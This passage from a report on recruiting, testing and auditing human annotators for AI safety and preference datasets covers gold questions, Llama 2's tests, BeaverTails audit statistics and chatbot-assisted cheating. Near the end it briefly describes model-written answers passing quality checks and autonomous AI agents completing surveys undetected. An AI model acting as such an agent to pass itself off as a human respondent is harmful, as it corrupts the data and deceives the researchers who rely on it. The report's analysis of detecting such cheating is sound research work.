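| 3 | 1 | 14% | 88% |
| 3 | 2 | 1% | 50% |
| 10 | 3 | 1% | 95% |
| 20 | 2 | 26% | Over 99% |
| 20 | 5 | 0.3% | 99% |

No threshold works well with three checks. The strict rule removes one careful person in seven, and the forgiving rule keeps half of the careless ones. Ten checks separate the two groups fairly well, but the number of failures allowed has to grow with the number of checks.

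Hakimi and colleagues excluded a second person who had passed the attention checks. This annotator's average kappa with the others was only 0.13 on the question about negative portrayal. The person apparently read the comments but either applied the question differently or held different views about what counts as hostile. Attention checks can't detect either, and researchers can't tell from a low kappa which one caused the disagreement.

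The remaining six annotators passed every attention check in the main round, but their alpha on the final labels was only 0.43, down from 0.49 in the previous round. Much of the disagreement came from the material, since pairs of annotators agreed on more than 90% of comments about clear-cut topics but only 56–69% of comments about contested ones. The six were evidently doing the work properly. An expert who relabeled 120 comments without seeing their answers agreed with their majority vote 88% of the time, and 96% of the time when the vote was unanimous.

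As with Sparrow, the wording of the question seems to have mattered more than the annotators' attention. In an earlier trial, ten other people answered a single question about whether a comment was anti-immigrant, and their kappa was only 0.175. The researchers noticed that these annotators were inconsistent about where criticizing a policy became attacking a group, and then split the question in two. The people and the comparisons also differed, so the improvement can't be attributed entirely to the new questions.

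### When to ask, and when to replace the questions

Hakimi and colleagues used about ten attention checks per 100 items in the qualification test, five in the next round and three in the main work. Someone who failed half of the checks would reach two failures after about 40 items in the qualification test, but only after about 133 in the main work. More checks at the beginning expose careless people before they have produced much data. The researchers still need some checks later because a good annotator may become tired or bored.

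Long tests become less effective when annotators adjust their effort to the pass mark. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* analyzes a scheme in which annotators earn a bonus for passing. If their effort were fixed, the uncertainty about whether someone passed would shrink exponentially as the researchers added questions. But an annotator who expects to pass comfortably can save effort by working a little less carefully, until they are close enough to the pass mark for luck to matter again. With $n$ gold questions, the variance of the pass-or-fail result then shrinks only in proportion to

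$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n \log n}}$$

By this formula, going from 25 questions to 100 cuts the variance by a little more than half.

Annotators can also learn to recognize gold questions, so researchers should keep a large set and renew it regularly. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) mentions two ways to get new ones. Researchers can generate them by program, as CrowdFlower did, or have experts confirm some of the answers annotators have already given. The second method suits safety labeling well because the new gold questions are drawn from ordinary work and look like the rest of it.

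*A Survey on Task Assignment in Crowdsourcing* (2021) points out that some gold questions can also teach annotators if they see the correct answer afterwards. An annotator who has seen the answer can't usefully take the same question again, so researchers need separate questions for teaching and testing.

Researchers can also test whether their gold questions are working. *Ensuring Reliable Participation in Subjective Video Quality Tests Across Platforms* (2025) describes a study in which researchers put two new sets of gold questions into each session. They used one set to decide whose work to keep and the other only to measure the accuracy of the people who remained. If those people do badly on the second set, the first has let too many careless annotators through.

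## Llama 2's four tests and its reviewers

Meta wanted annotators for its Llama 2 language models who agreed with its own staff, so it gave candidates four tests. Two years later, it built the Community Alignment dataset to record how people's preferences differ. *LLAMA 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes the four tests and their pass marks in an appendix, which is still the fullest such account from a large developer.

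Annotators did two kinds of work for Llama 2. They wrote messages and good answers to them for the model to imitate, and Meta collected 27,540 of these examples. They also wrote messages to the model and chose the better of two answers, which produced about 1.4 million comparisons. Meta had reviewers check the annotators' work.

### The four tests

| Test | What the candidate did | Pass mark | What it mainly measured |
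|---|---|---|---|
| Language | Timed sections on grammar, reading comprehension and writing style, 50 minutes in all | 90% on the first section, then an average score of 4 on the other two | Skill |
| Sensitive topics | 42 questions on sensitive topics, ranking answers and writing two answers | 80% agreement with Meta's criteria, and 4 out of 5 for the written answers | Agreement with Meta's policy, with some writing skill |
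| Quality | 31 questions on grading and ranking answers | Agreement with Meta's team on more than 26 | Agreement with the team's preferences |
| Writing | Answers to at least 6 of 18 prompts | Average score above 4 | Skill, as judged by Meta |

The sensitive-topics test resembles OpenAI's shorter screening test for InstructGPT, but OpenAI had separate cutoffs for flagging sensitive text and ranking answers. Meta seems to have used a single 80% pass mark for both, so a candidate could make up for poor judgment on sensitive topics by ranking well. Suppose 20 of the questions were about sensitive topics, 20 were about ranking and two required written answers. A candidate who matched Meta on only 13 of the sensitive questions could still pass by matching it on 19 of the ranking questions.

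For the quality test, Meta first collected answers from several members of its team. Candidates had to match the team on at least 27 of 31 questions, or 87%. Someone whose true agreement with the team was 90% would pass about 81% of the time, and someone at 80% would pass about 23% of the time. A candidate at 73%, the rate at which OpenAI's summarization researchers agreed with each other, would pass about 5% of the time. Meta's staff may have agreed with one another more often than that. Touvron and colleagues don't say how they settled disagreements within the team.

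A candidate who failed the sensitive-topics test might do better after rereading Meta's written guidelines on those topics. The quality test is harder to study for because it depends on which answer the team prefers.

In the writing test, candidates chose which of the 18 prompts to answer. Someone who writes well about cooking but badly about self-harm could have chosen cooking prompts, if there were any. Making a few difficult prompts compulsory would have been better for safety work.

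### When agreement is the wrong test

Choosing people who agree with the company makes sense when they will write answers that follow its policy, but less so when they will judge whether the finished model is any good. Touvron and colleagues acknowledged a related problem, that the content standards in their safety evaluations were likely to be biased in favor of Meta's models.

*Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), a study of judgments made by language models, used a stricter arrangement. The researchers wrote the questions and guidelines, but a separate team recruited the 46 annotators, checked their work and handled all contact with them. This team could exclude someone for failing attention checks or disagreeing with other annotators, but not for reasons involving either measure under study. It excluded one person, and restoring that person's 14 reviews changed the main result only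 from 72.4% to 72.3%.

### How four tests multiply

Meta did not publish its pass rates. As an illustration, suppose that 70% of candidates pass each test and that passing one test says nothing about passing the next. The share who pass all four is

$$0.7^4 \approx 0.24$$

Out of 100 applicants, 70 would remain after the language test, 49 after the sensitive-topics test, 34 after the quality test and 24 after the writing test. Meta would need about 208 applicants to hire 50 people.

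In reality the results are probably related. A good writer has an advantage in three of the four tests, and someone who shares Meta's views on sensitive topics may also prefer the same answers. If the same people passed every test, 70 of the 100 would remain, but three of the tests would be useless, because they would remove nobody whom the fourth let through.

Published pass rates for single tests vary widely. In *SafeTutors* (2026), a project on the safety of AI tutors, 24 of 33 online workers passed a ten-question test, which is close to a 70% pass rate. Only 24 of 100 people passed DeepMind's test for GopherCite, so one hard test can exclude as many people as four easier ones. *Can LLMs Follow the Pulse of a Crisis?* (2026), a study of opinions about an uprising in Bangladesh, required a kappa of at least 0.65, and all 14 annotators passed with scores from 0.66 to 0.81.

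Putting the writing test last reduces the work for researchers, because someone at Meta had to read every answer. If 100 people apply and 70% pass each test, that order means reading about 206 answers, instead of 600 if the writing test came first. The tests burden candidates more than researchers, since many candidates spend hours on them and never get the job.

Several tests in a row can also turn small differences between groups into large ones. Suppose half of the applicants grew up speaking English and pass each test 80% of the time, while the other half learned it later and pass 60% of the time. After four independent tests, 41% of the first group and 13% of the second would remain, so people who learned English later would make up about a quarter of the team. The same could happen to people whose views on sensitive topics differ from those of Meta's staff. As *Decoding Alignment* points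 out, Meta did not disclose how many annotators it hired or who they were, so outsiders can't tell whether this happened.

One remedy is to give people only the tests their job requires. An annotator who compares answers needs to read well but doesn't need to write polished prose. In the illustration, dropping the language and writing tests for these annotators would raise the share who pass from 24% to 49%. A short reading test could replace the two tests.

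### What the reviewers did

Passing four tests did not guarantee that an annotator's answers would reach the model. Meta had a team of what it called highly skilled content managers review the annotations and approve the ones it would use. An answer had to meet four criteria:

- It was consistent with the earlier conversation.
- It followed the instructions in the user's message.
- It had no mistakes in grammar, spelling or other aspects of writing.
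- It did not promote or enable crime, behavior dangerous to the user or others, abuse, or sexually explicit content.

If an answer needed only small changes to its language, structure or style, the reviewer made them and approved it. If it needed major changes, the reviewer rejected it and wrote feedback on how to improve it.

Review works well for written answers because many of their faults are easy to point out. An annotator who ignored half of the user's question can see the mistake and will usually accept the correction. Reviewers can also fix a few spelling mistakes and keep an otherwise good answer, while a test or a gold question only shows that the annotator makes such mistakes.

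Meta asked annotators to write truthful answers, but did not include truthfulness among the four criteria reviewers had to check. A clear, polite answer that gives the wrong date for a treaty meets all four. Reviewers may well have corrected such mistakes when they noticed them, but checking facts takes much longer than checking grammar, and people under time pressure tend to skip work that isn't required.

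Touvron and colleagues compared 180 of the annotators' written answers with answers from a model trained on such examples. They were surprised to find that the model's answers were often just as good, even with the tests and reviewers in place. They concluded that they could put more of their annotators' effort into comparing answers.

Meta also found that examples from different vendors and platforms led to markedly different model performance, so it had good reason to check the work itself instead of relying on the vendors.

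### Why preference labels are harder to review

A reviewer's disagreement with a preference label is often just a second opinion. Suppose an annotator and a reviewer each pick the better answer 75% of the time and make their mistakes independently. If the reviewer's choice replaces the annotator's, the final label is still right 75% of the time, but the developer has paid for two judgments. If the reviewer is right 85% of the time, the labels improve, but the developer could have gotten the same accuracy by having the reviewer do the labeling alone.

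The developer could instead keep only the labels that both people agree on. In the 75% example, it would keep 62.5% of the labels, and 90% of those would be right. But half of the labels it threw away would have been right, and many of them would be for difficult cases that the model needs to learn about.

Reviewing every comparison would also have taken a great deal of work. An average comparison in Meta's data included a conversation of about 800 tokens, or roughly 600 words, and a second answer of perhaps 175 words. If each took three minutes to review, 1.4 million comparisons would take about 35 years of full-time work, compared with a little over one year for reviewing 27,540 written answers at five minutes each. Checking samples of finished batches, as the BeaverTails project did, takes less time.

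Reviewers are more useful for preference labels when there is a definite rule to apply. In the safety comparisons, Meta's annotators also marked whether each answer was safe. Meta assumed that people would prefer the safer answer, so it left out any comparison in which the annotator had preferred an unsafe answer to a safe one. This rule would catch someone who clicked on the wrong answer, and applying it doesn't require a reviewer. It can't help when both answers are unsafe, as they were in 35% of the safety comparisons that Meta kept.

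Annotators also recorded how strongly they preferred an answer, which could help a developer decide which labels to review. Meta's safety reward model predicted 94% of the safety labels marked "significantly better", but only 55% of those marked "negligibly better" or "unsure". A reviewer would learn little from disagreeing with an annotator who was unsure. Reviewing the 6% of strong preferences that the model got wrong would be more useful, because either the annotator made a clear mistake or the model failed to learn something important.

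Some projects send a reviewer only the items on which annotators disagree. For *ReportLogic* (2026), a project on the logic of AI-written research reports, three annotators compared each pair of reports. If all three gave different verdicts, or their disagreement suggested a real ambiguity, an expert reviewed the reports and the annotators' reasons. In the study of the Bangladesh uprising, two annotators labeled each comment. Disagreements went to a senior validator, and the hardest cases went to a small panel. The study kept the original labels, so researchers can still see where annotators disagreed.

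Sending only disagreements to an expert saves the expert's time, but nobody reviews a mistake that all the annotators make. In the German hate speech study by Hakimi and colleagues, the expert disagreed with about 4% of the labels on which annotators had been unanimous. Under this rule, those labels would have gone into the data unreviewed.

### Checking the reviewers

Touvron and colleagues don't describe how Meta chose its reviewers or checked their work. A careless reviewer can do more damage than a careless annotator, because each reviewer checks the work of several annotators. Careless reviewing is also easy to miss, because a reviewer who approves everything will usually be right if most answers are acceptable.

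Researchers could measure this by planting answers with known faults. If a reviewer approves 10 out of 50 planted answers, the estimated miss rate is 20%, with a margin of error of about 11 points. If 10% of submitted answers have a serious fault and reviewers miss 20% of those, about 2% of the approved answers would be faulty, or roughly 600 in a dataset the size of Llama 2's. Some of the planted answers should have faults that are not on the reviewers' list, such as a false statement in a well-written answer.

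*EHR-Bench* (2026), a Chinese benchmark for AI systems used in recruitment, had one expert review every item, another handle the cases that needed more attention, and a third settle disagreements. The experts could mark an item as pending instead of forcing a decision. The project also spot-checked 1,250 records, had people independently label 760 a second time, and reviewed 300 anchor examples. Independent labeling is especially valuable because someone who has seen a colleague's answer may be inclined to accept it.

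Another option is to show reviewers the same item twice, some time apart. A reviewer who approves an answer in March and rejects it in April is applying the criteria inconsistently, whichever decision was right. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating items adds 5–10% to the cost of annotation. Projects should also save each answer as it was before the reviewer edited it. Otherwise, nobody looking at the finished data will notice an annotator who keeps making the same mistake or a reviewer who rewrites everything to suit their own taste.

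### Who took the tests

*Decoding Alignment* treats Meta's four tests as part of the work on written examples, and says that nobody outside Meta can tell whether the annotators who supplied preference labels by comparing answers took them too. It also suggests that reviewers checked only written examples, which fits the review criteria about grammar and following instructions.

Some evidence suggests that the tests applied more widely. Touvron and colleagues say they used the tests to select people for their "different data collection tasks", and two of the tests included ranking answers, which annotators who only write answers would not need to do. But the writing test makes little sense for annotators hired only to compare answers. Meta may have used one team for everything, or let some annotators skip part of the process.

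The uncertainty matters because there were about 50 times as many comparisons as written examples. The paper also gives no figure for how often the annotators who made the comparisons agreed with one another. The closest figure comes from Meta's evaluation of the finished models, in which three people judged each pair of answers for helpfulness. Their agreement was between 0.37 and 0.55 on Gwet's AC2, another chance-corrected measure, and was lowest when the two models were about equally good. Touvron and colleagues don't say whether these people had taken the tests either.

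### PLLuM's recruitment

A Polish project used a similar approach and stated explicitly that it applied to preference labels. *PLLuM* (Kocoń, Piasecki and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of Polish language models that six research institutions developed with government funding. About 40% of the annotators came from those institutions, and the rest were outside contractors.

The project received 70 applications for the outside jobs. Candidates rated model answers for accuracy, safety, fairness and language, corrected faulty answers, wrote better ones where necessary, and briefly explained their low ratings and corrections. The researchers chose people whose ratings matched the experts' and who gave clear reasons, and also looked for subject knowledge.

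All annotators then rated and ranked 100 practice items that experts had already labeled. They received individual reports on their mistakes and discussed difficult cases as a group. Only those who agreed with the experts often enough could start the real work, but Kocoń and colleagues did not publish the threshold. The practice set was about three times as long as Meta's quality test, so it measured agreement more precisely. The feedback also gave people who had misread the guidelines a chance to improve.

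The outside contractors worked only on neutral prompts. Prompts about controversial, toxic or otherwise sensitive subjects went to annotators at NASK, a national research institute, who had extra training. This protected contractors from distressing material and gave the hardest decisions to people the project knew well. But it also meant that the staff of a single institute decided how the models should handle Poland's most divisive subjects, where a wider range of annotators would have been most useful.

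When none of the model's answers was good enough, PLLuM's annotators could write their own, and the project ranked that answer first. This solves a problem in Anthropic's and Meta's safety data, where annotators often had to choose between two harmful answers.

Senior annotators spot-checked every batch and looked for warning signs such as extreme ratings or unusually frequent skipping. Annotators could skip up to 40% of ranking tasks, compared with 5% of rating tasks. The 40% limit probably reduced guessing, but it may also have left many of the hardest comparisons out of the data.

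### What developers disclose now

The large developers now disclose almost nothing about how they select the annotators for their main models. *Decoding Alignment* examined their documents up to August 2025 and found no account of selection tests from OpenAI after InstructGPT or from Meta after Llama 2. Google said that it considered diversity in age, gender and ethnicity for some of its Gemini data work, but did not describe how it screened or trained annotators. A short passage in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July 2026, says that the company hires crowd workers through outside platforms to choose between answers, evaluate safety and try to provoke bad behavior. It adds that the platforms must meet Anthropic's standards on pay and well-being, but does not mention a selection test or an agreement rate. Meta's detailed account of the Community Alignment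 dataset is an exception, but it describes a research dataset and not the training of a Llama model. Companies may be keeping their methods secret, but *Decoding Alignment* also suggests that they have little new to report about human feedback, or now rely more on data written by models. Stanford (2025) reported a broader decline in transparency, with AI companies scoring an average of 40 out of 100 on a general index, well below the previous year.

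## Batch audits in BeaverTails and Safe RLHF

Researchers at Peking University needed several hundred thousand harm judgments, and they accepted or rejected whole batches after checking a sample, whereas Meta's reviewers approved or rejected individual answers. Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023) describe the resulting dataset in *BeaverTails*. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) used the same kind of labels in *Safe RLHF* to train a model in three rounds. Each paper reports 70 annotators, apparently the same people, working full-time through a vendor. The research team was much smaller, and the BeaverTails paper has ten authors.

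The annotators judged each question and the model's answer as a pair, so a dangerous question could still make a safe pair if the answer removed the danger. They also ranked several answers to the same question, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The helpfulness ranking ignored safety, so a detailed recipe for methamphetamine counted as very helpful. In the larger BeaverTails release, an average of 3.3 annotators labeled each of 99,734 pairs, which produced about 334,000 safety labels.

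### From the entry test to an accepted batch

The vendor, AIJet Data, recruited and managed the annotators, and the researchers did not deal with them directly. The researchers agreed to pay AIJet more than the market rate so that it could be selective. About 200 candidates took a test, and AIJet contracted only those whose answers matched at least 90% of the researchers' answers. Ji and colleagues did not publish the number of questions on the test.

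Each batch then went through four steps:

1. One annotator finished the batch.
2. AIJet's quality team reviewed every item in it, using the researchers' standards.
3. The researchers checked a sample of at least 10% of the items.
4. They accepted the batch if they agreed with at least 90% of the sampled labels. At least two researchers had to approve a rejection.

AIJet's quality team also collected annotators' questions and discussed them with the researchers, almost every day in April and May.

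### Two weeks of rejected batches

The researchers rejected every batch for the first two weeks, and AIJet urgently asked for several face-to-face meetings. Agreement was then between 60% and 70%, and it rose gradually to between 88% and 92% over two months.

The two sides disagreed mainly about what makes an answer to a harmful question harmless. They disputed whether an incorrect answer is also harmful, and how a model should handle subjects such as gun control and marijuana legalization. At that stage, annotators judged the safety of each pair and ranked the answers in a single step, with only simple safety criteria from the researchers.

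These disputes also ruined much of the ranking data, because the researchers required every safe answer to rank above every unsafe one for harmlessness. Six answers to a question give 15 pairwise comparisons, and a wrong safety label on one answer can reverse up to five of them.

The researchers responded by splitting the work into two stages. Annotators first decided whether the pair posed a risk in each of 14 categories of harm, such as privacy violation and self-harm. A pair was safe only if it posed no risk in any category. In the second stage, annotators ranked the answers with the safety labels visible. They could flag any label they thought was wrong, and the researchers would correct the data.

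The written guidelines also covered both disputes. False statements counted as harmful only if they concerned personal safety, law or morality. An answer that confused the events of January 6, 2021 with a Ukrainian election was therefore safe, but bad advice about eating large amounts of salt was unsafe. Answers on political controversies were safe if they stayed neutral and presented both sides, and unsafe if they expressed a strong personal opinion.

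### Clearer rules or better annotators

Ji and colleagues credit the two-stage process with an increase of about 15% in agreement. Overall, agreement rose by 25 points, from 65% to 90%, using the midpoint of each range. The new process accounts for 15 of those points if the 15% means percentage points, or about 10 if it means 15% of the starting level. Either way, roughly half of the improvement came with the clearer rules. The rest could have come from practice, the daily discussions, or AIJet's reviewers getting better at catching mistakes. Ji and colleagues don't mention replacing any annotators.

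This division is rough because all the changes happened in the same two months. Part of the increase could also come from how the researchers counted agreement. If they scored each of the 14 category answers separately, agreement would have risen automatically, since most pairs involve only a few kinds of harm and the remaining answers are an easy "no". The paper doesn't define what counted as one agreement.

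Every annotator had matched at least 90% of the researchers' answers on the entry test before being hired, but only 60–70% on real work. Luck can't explain the drop. On a 20-question test, someone with a true agreement of 65% would reach 90% about 1% of the time, so only about two of 200 such candidates would have passed. The test questions must have been clearer than the real items or avoided the disputed issues, so these annotators could apply the researchers' standards where the standards were clear.

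AIJet's quality team had also reviewed every item in those early batches before the researchers saw them. The reviewers evidently shared the annotators' understanding of harmlessness, so their review couldn't correct it.

Safe RLHF provides the best evidence that the question put to annotators matters. Dai and colleagues had the answers from their first round of training labeled again, asking for one overall preference instead of separate rankings for helpfulness and harmlessness. They kept the rest of the labeling procedure the same.

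| | Separate rankings | One overall preference |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between annotators | 69.0% (helpfulness), 66.5% (safety) | 61.7% |
| Agreement with researchers in the audit | At least 90% | Below 80% |

Agreement with the researchers fell by more than 10 points when the question changed, even though the annotators were no less careful. Annotators asked for an overall preference have to decide how much helpfulness to give up for safety, and sensible people often decide differently. The comparison probably exaggerates the effect somewhat, because the annotators had more practice with separate rankings. It still suggests that a team whose batches keep failing should examine its instructions before dismissing annotators.

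### Why the researchers did not demand 100%

Ji and colleagues gave two reasons for accepting 90% agreement. Complete agreement was unrealistic, and no vendor could have delivered it at a profit. Requiring it could also have brought more of the researchers' biases into the data. Annotators who must match the researchers every time will learn to guess their answers, and the labels from 70 annotators then reflect the opinions of ten researchers.

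The 90% rule reduces this danger but does not remove it, because batches still pass or fail based on the researchers' answers. The annotators also had similar cultural backgrounds, which Ji and colleagues acknowledged as a limitation.

Still, 90% is surprisingly high for this kind of work, given that OpenAI's researchers agreed with one another on only 73% of summary comparisons. The agreement between BeaverTails annotators helps to explain it. By the formula applied earlier to OpenAI's researchers, two people who each match the answer key on 90% of yes-or-no labels should agree with each other on 82% of them (0.9² + 0.1²). The annotators agreed on 81.7% of safety labels, almost exactly as predicted. They agreed on only 60.9% of harmlessness rankings, which by the same formula corresponds to matching the researchers about 73% of the time.

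The rankings could still have passed at 90% if the researchers checked whether each annotator's answer was acceptable. Dai and colleagues call the figure an "approval rate", which suggests they did this. A researcher who sees a reasonable ranking may approve it even if they would have chosen the opposite one. This is arguably fairer to the annotator when comparisons are close, but it makes 90% approval a much weaker result than 90% agreement between people who labeled the items separately. A team can get the stricter measure by hiding the annotator's label until the researcher has chosen one.

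### How many items to check

Factories use the same method, called acceptance sampling, to decide whether to accept a shipment of parts. A sample can lead researchers to accept a bad batch or reject a good one. The table shows how often a batch would pass the 90% rule, depending on the number of items checked and the agreement the researchers would find if they checked the whole batch.

| Items checked | True agreement 80% | 85% | 90% | 95% |
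|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 21% | 40% | 68% | 92% |
| 50 | 5% | 22% | 62% | 96% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 10% | 58% | 99% |
| 200 | Under 0.1% | 3% | 56% | Over 99% |

A batch with a true agreement of 85% should fail, but it passes about 10% of the time if the researchers check 100 items and about 40% of the time if they check 20. A batch at exactly 90% passes a little more than half the time, however many items they check. To pass a 100-item check 19 times out of 20, a vendor needs a true agreement of about 94%. If AIJet's true agreement after two months was between 88% and 92%, its batches would have passed a 100-item check between a third and four-fifths of the time, so rejections would have remained common.

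The Peking researchers set their sample as a percentage, and they did not publish the size of a batch. Ten percent is 20 items from a batch of 200 but 200 items from a batch of 2,000, and the table shows how different those two audits are. The typical error in the estimated agreement depends on the number of items checked, $n$, the size of the batch, $N$, and the true agreement, $p$:

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} \times \sqrt{\frac{N-n}{N-1}}$$

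Batch size affects only the second factor, which is close to 1 unless the researchers check a large part of the batch. For a true agreement of 85%, checking 100 items out of 1,000 gives a typical error of 3.4 percentage points. Checking 100 out of 100,000, a thousandth of the batch, gives 3.6 points. Checking 20 out of 200 gives 7.6 points.

Checking a fixed number of items per batch can also save time compared with checking 10%. Ten percent of BeaverTails' safety labels is about 33,000, which would take one person about 70 eight-hour days to check at a minute each, excluding rankings. If the batches had contained 2,000 items, a fixed sample of 100 would have halved the work. With batches of 200, the same sample would have meant checking half of every batch, and the researchers could sensibly have combined batches instead. Since one annotator completed each batch, five 20-item checks of the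 same person's work add up to a 100-item check of that person.

Requiring two researchers to approve a rejection protects annotators from one researcher's unusual opinions, but it also makes the audit more lenient. Suppose the second researcher checks a fresh sample of 100 items whenever the first finds a batch below 90%, and the batch fails only if both samples fall below 90%. A batch with a true agreement of 90% would then pass 83% of the time instead of 58%, and one at 85% would pass 19% of the time instead of 10%.

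A vendor can also get a bad batch through by resubmitting it. If the vendor resubmits an 85% batch unchanged and the researchers draw a new 20-item sample each time, the batch has a 79% chance of passing within three attempts. With 100-item samples, the chance is 27%. Researchers can prevent this by including some of the previously failed items in the next check.

### When harmful items are rare

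BeaverTails used questions written to provoke harmful answers, so 55% of its question-answer pairs were unsafe. An annotator who marked everything safe would therefore have failed every audit. The same annotator could pass if harmful items were rare, which is also true of OpenAI's flagging test.

For a project at Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues trained a classifier to block any story continuation that injured a character (*Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability*, 2022). They chose injuries because ordinary people can recognize them easily. An injury had to be new, or worse than the story had already implied, and at least as bad as a bruise or a cut. Illness and death also counted.

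More than 100 people labeled text for the project, but 25 of them supplied over 95% of the labels. Each had to match the staff's answers on ten gold questions, and the researchers audited some of their later work. Most training items had only one annotator each. Two people labeled every test item, because mistakes there would distort the final results, and a more trusted auditor settled any disagreement.

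Of the 100,033 ordinary test items, 2,447 (2.4%) contained an injury. The two annotators disagreed on 391 of all the items (0.39%). An annotator who always answered "no injury" would have been right on 97.6% of the items and would have passed an audit with a 90% threshold.

A less extreme case is harder to spot. Suppose a batch of 1,000 items contains 24 injuries, about the same proportion as in Redwood's test data.

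| | Labeled as an injury | Labeled as no injury |
|---|---|---|
| Injury | 6 | 18 |
| No injury | 10 | 966 |

The annotator is right on 972 items, or 97.2%, but misses three-quarters of the injuries. A random sample of 100 items would contain two or three injuries on average, and 8% of such samples would contain none.

The researchers should therefore sample flagged and unflagged items separately. They could check all 16 flagged items here and would find that 10 are wrong. They could then check 100 unflagged items and would find about two missed injuries. That rate implies about 20 missed injuries among the 984 unflagged items, compared with only six that the annotator found. The audit needs a separate pass mark for the share of injuries found, because overall agreement can be high even when the annotator misses most of them.

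Checking unflagged items is a slow way to find errors, since almost all of them are correct. A classifier can help choose which ones to check. Redwood's classifiers rejected about a quarter of the harmless test items but missed only two or three of the 2,447 injuries. If the researchers in the example sampled only the unflagged items that such a classifier rejected, 100 checks would find about seven missed injuries instead of two. They should still check some of the others at random, because the classifier was trained on annotators' labels and may miss the same injuries they do.

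Ji and colleagues note that child abuse and animal abuse were underrepresented in BeaverTails. Annotators could have mislabeled most of the child abuse cases without lowering overall agreement much, so an audit of such data should include a minimum number of items from each rare category.

### What double labeling can miss

Redwood's trusted auditor saw only the disagreements, so nobody caught an injury that both annotators had missed. If all 391 disagreements were injuries that one annotator missed, and the two made their mistakes independently, each annotator missed about 9% of the injuries, and about 19 injuries got past both. If only half of the disagreements were missed injuries, about four got past both. Subtle injuries are easy for everyone to miss, so the real number could be higher.

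Nineteen wrong labels in 100,000, a trivial number in most projects, could matter here because the researchers were counting only two or three errors per classifier. A few injuries missed by both the annotators and the classifier could have doubled the true error rate. The errors they counted were also doubtful. At least one classifier misclassified each of four different items, and when the researchers reread them, they considered only one clearly an injury. In another, a character remarks that Logan "didn't look so good" the last time they met, which could mean he was hurt, ill or drunk.

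The same annotators gave different labels to 10.2% of the examples that people had written to fool the classifier, compared with 0.39% of other examples. With a fixed pass mark, a batch of difficult items can therefore fail and a batch of easy ones can pass even when the annotator has worked equally carefully on both, so researchers should compare batches only if the items are similar.

A misunderstanding with the vendor also left the ordinary test items without the intended "Unsure" option, and the researchers then removed it from the difficult items to keep the two sets consistent. Annotators had to choose yes or no, and they labeled many borderline examples as injuries. The researchers would have caught the missing option sooner if they had checked a sample of finished labels early on.

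Redwood Research's *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* describes the original aim as a system that never produced an injury, as far as the team could tell. The project fell short of this aim. Demonstrating such a low failure rate requires test labels with even fewer errors, and an audit based on 90% agreement is far from sufficient to ensure that.

### What PKU-SafeRLHF changed

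The Peking group released a larger successor, *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024), the following year. *PKU-SafeRLHF* used 28 full-time annotators and eight reviewers, increased the number of harm categories from 14 to 19, and had annotators grade the harm in unsafe pairs as minor, moderate or severe. Annotators could also withdraw items that were invalid, depended purely on taste or required expert knowledge. Allowing withdrawals reduces guessing, but it raises measured agreement partly by removing difficult items.

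The main change was in the audits. During BeaverTails, the quality team was the main bottleneck. It was hard to expand because each member had to talk to the researchers often, which took up the researchers' time. According to the 2024 paper, this team usually checked about 10% of the data, whereas the original BeaverTails paper describes a review of every item. Checking every item may have become impossible as the project grew.

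In the new procedure, each batch had to pass three checks:

| Who checked | Share of the batch | Agreement required |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-4 | 20% | 80% |
| Human quality team | 10% | 85% |
| Researchers | 5–10% | More than 85% |

The researchers checked fewer items and accepted lower agreement than in 2023. With a sample of 100, a batch whose true agreement is 80% would pass the new check about 8% of the time, compared with 0.6% under the old rule. The two checks before it would stop some of these batches.

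Ji and colleagues also measured how often each group agreed with the researchers. The rate was 83.8% for annotators, 85.6% for the quality team, 86.2% for GPT-4 and 88.2% for project managers. The annotators' average was below the threshold that batches had to meet. The quality team scored less than two points higher than the annotators, so a reviewer who overruled an annotator would often have been the one who disagreed with the researchers. GPT-4 did slightly better than the quality team, but its check of the annotators' work was not independent because it had suggested labels to them before they made their decisions.

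Models trained on the new data beat models trained on BeaverTails in more than 80% of direct comparisons, for both helpfulness and harmlessness. The improvement can't be attributed to the new audits alone, because the researchers had also improved the questions and filtered out garbled answers.

Some labels that passed these audits changed when PKU-SafeRLHF was relabeled under another set of rules, according to *CourtGuard* (2026), which presents a system for applying different safety policies. The changes were mainly in borderline cases, where an answer neutrally stated facts that could help someone cause harm. *CourtGuard* also cites overlapping categories as a cause. For example, the dataset has separate categories for economic crime and white-collar crime, and annotators often applied both to the same pair. An annotator and an auditor can easily agree that an answer is unsafe but choose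 different categories, so an audit should score the safety label and the category separately.

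## Annotators who use AI, and AI used to check annotators

GPT-4 agreed with the PKU-SafeRLHF researchers slightly more often than their human annotators did, so someone who pasted a screening test into it and copied the answers would have looked better than the average annotator on that team. Screening tests, gold questions and written explanations all depend on the person who submits an answer having made the judgment, which is no longer safe to assume now that people can use chatbots.

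### What a passed test no longer shows

Suppose honest applicants agree with the researchers on 70% of items and a chatbot agrees on 80%. On a 50-item test with a 75% cutoff, 22% of the honest applicants pass, compared with 81% of those who copy from the chatbot. If a quarter of the applicants copy, they make up 55% of those who pass. On a 200-item test, they make up 82%, so a longer test makes this problem worse, even though it helps when everyone works alone.

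Attention checks don't help much either. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, point out that language models answer typical attention and comprehension checks arguably better than people do. A model will follow an instruction like "select the first option" even after 200 items, when a person might be bored. Velutharambath and colleagues cite Westwood (2025) as evidence that model-written survey answers pass the standard quality checks. They also cite it on the more serious threat of autonomous AI agents, which can complete a whole survey without human involvement and are much harder to detect.

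Written reasons have also become less useful. Meta relied on them for the Community Alignment dataset because they let an annotator defend an unusual choice. But an annotator can now pick an answer at random and have a chatbot write a fluent justification for it.

Researchers can screen annotators with questions that models get wrong. hCaptcha, which sells bot-blocking tools, advertised a job with a screening question on Upwork, the site where OpenAI had found some of its annotators. By the company's count, nearly 80% of the replies used a language model, and every answer to the screening question was model-written and wrong. hCaptcha has a commercial interest in this result. A question like this also stops working once models can answer it correctly.

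### How common it is

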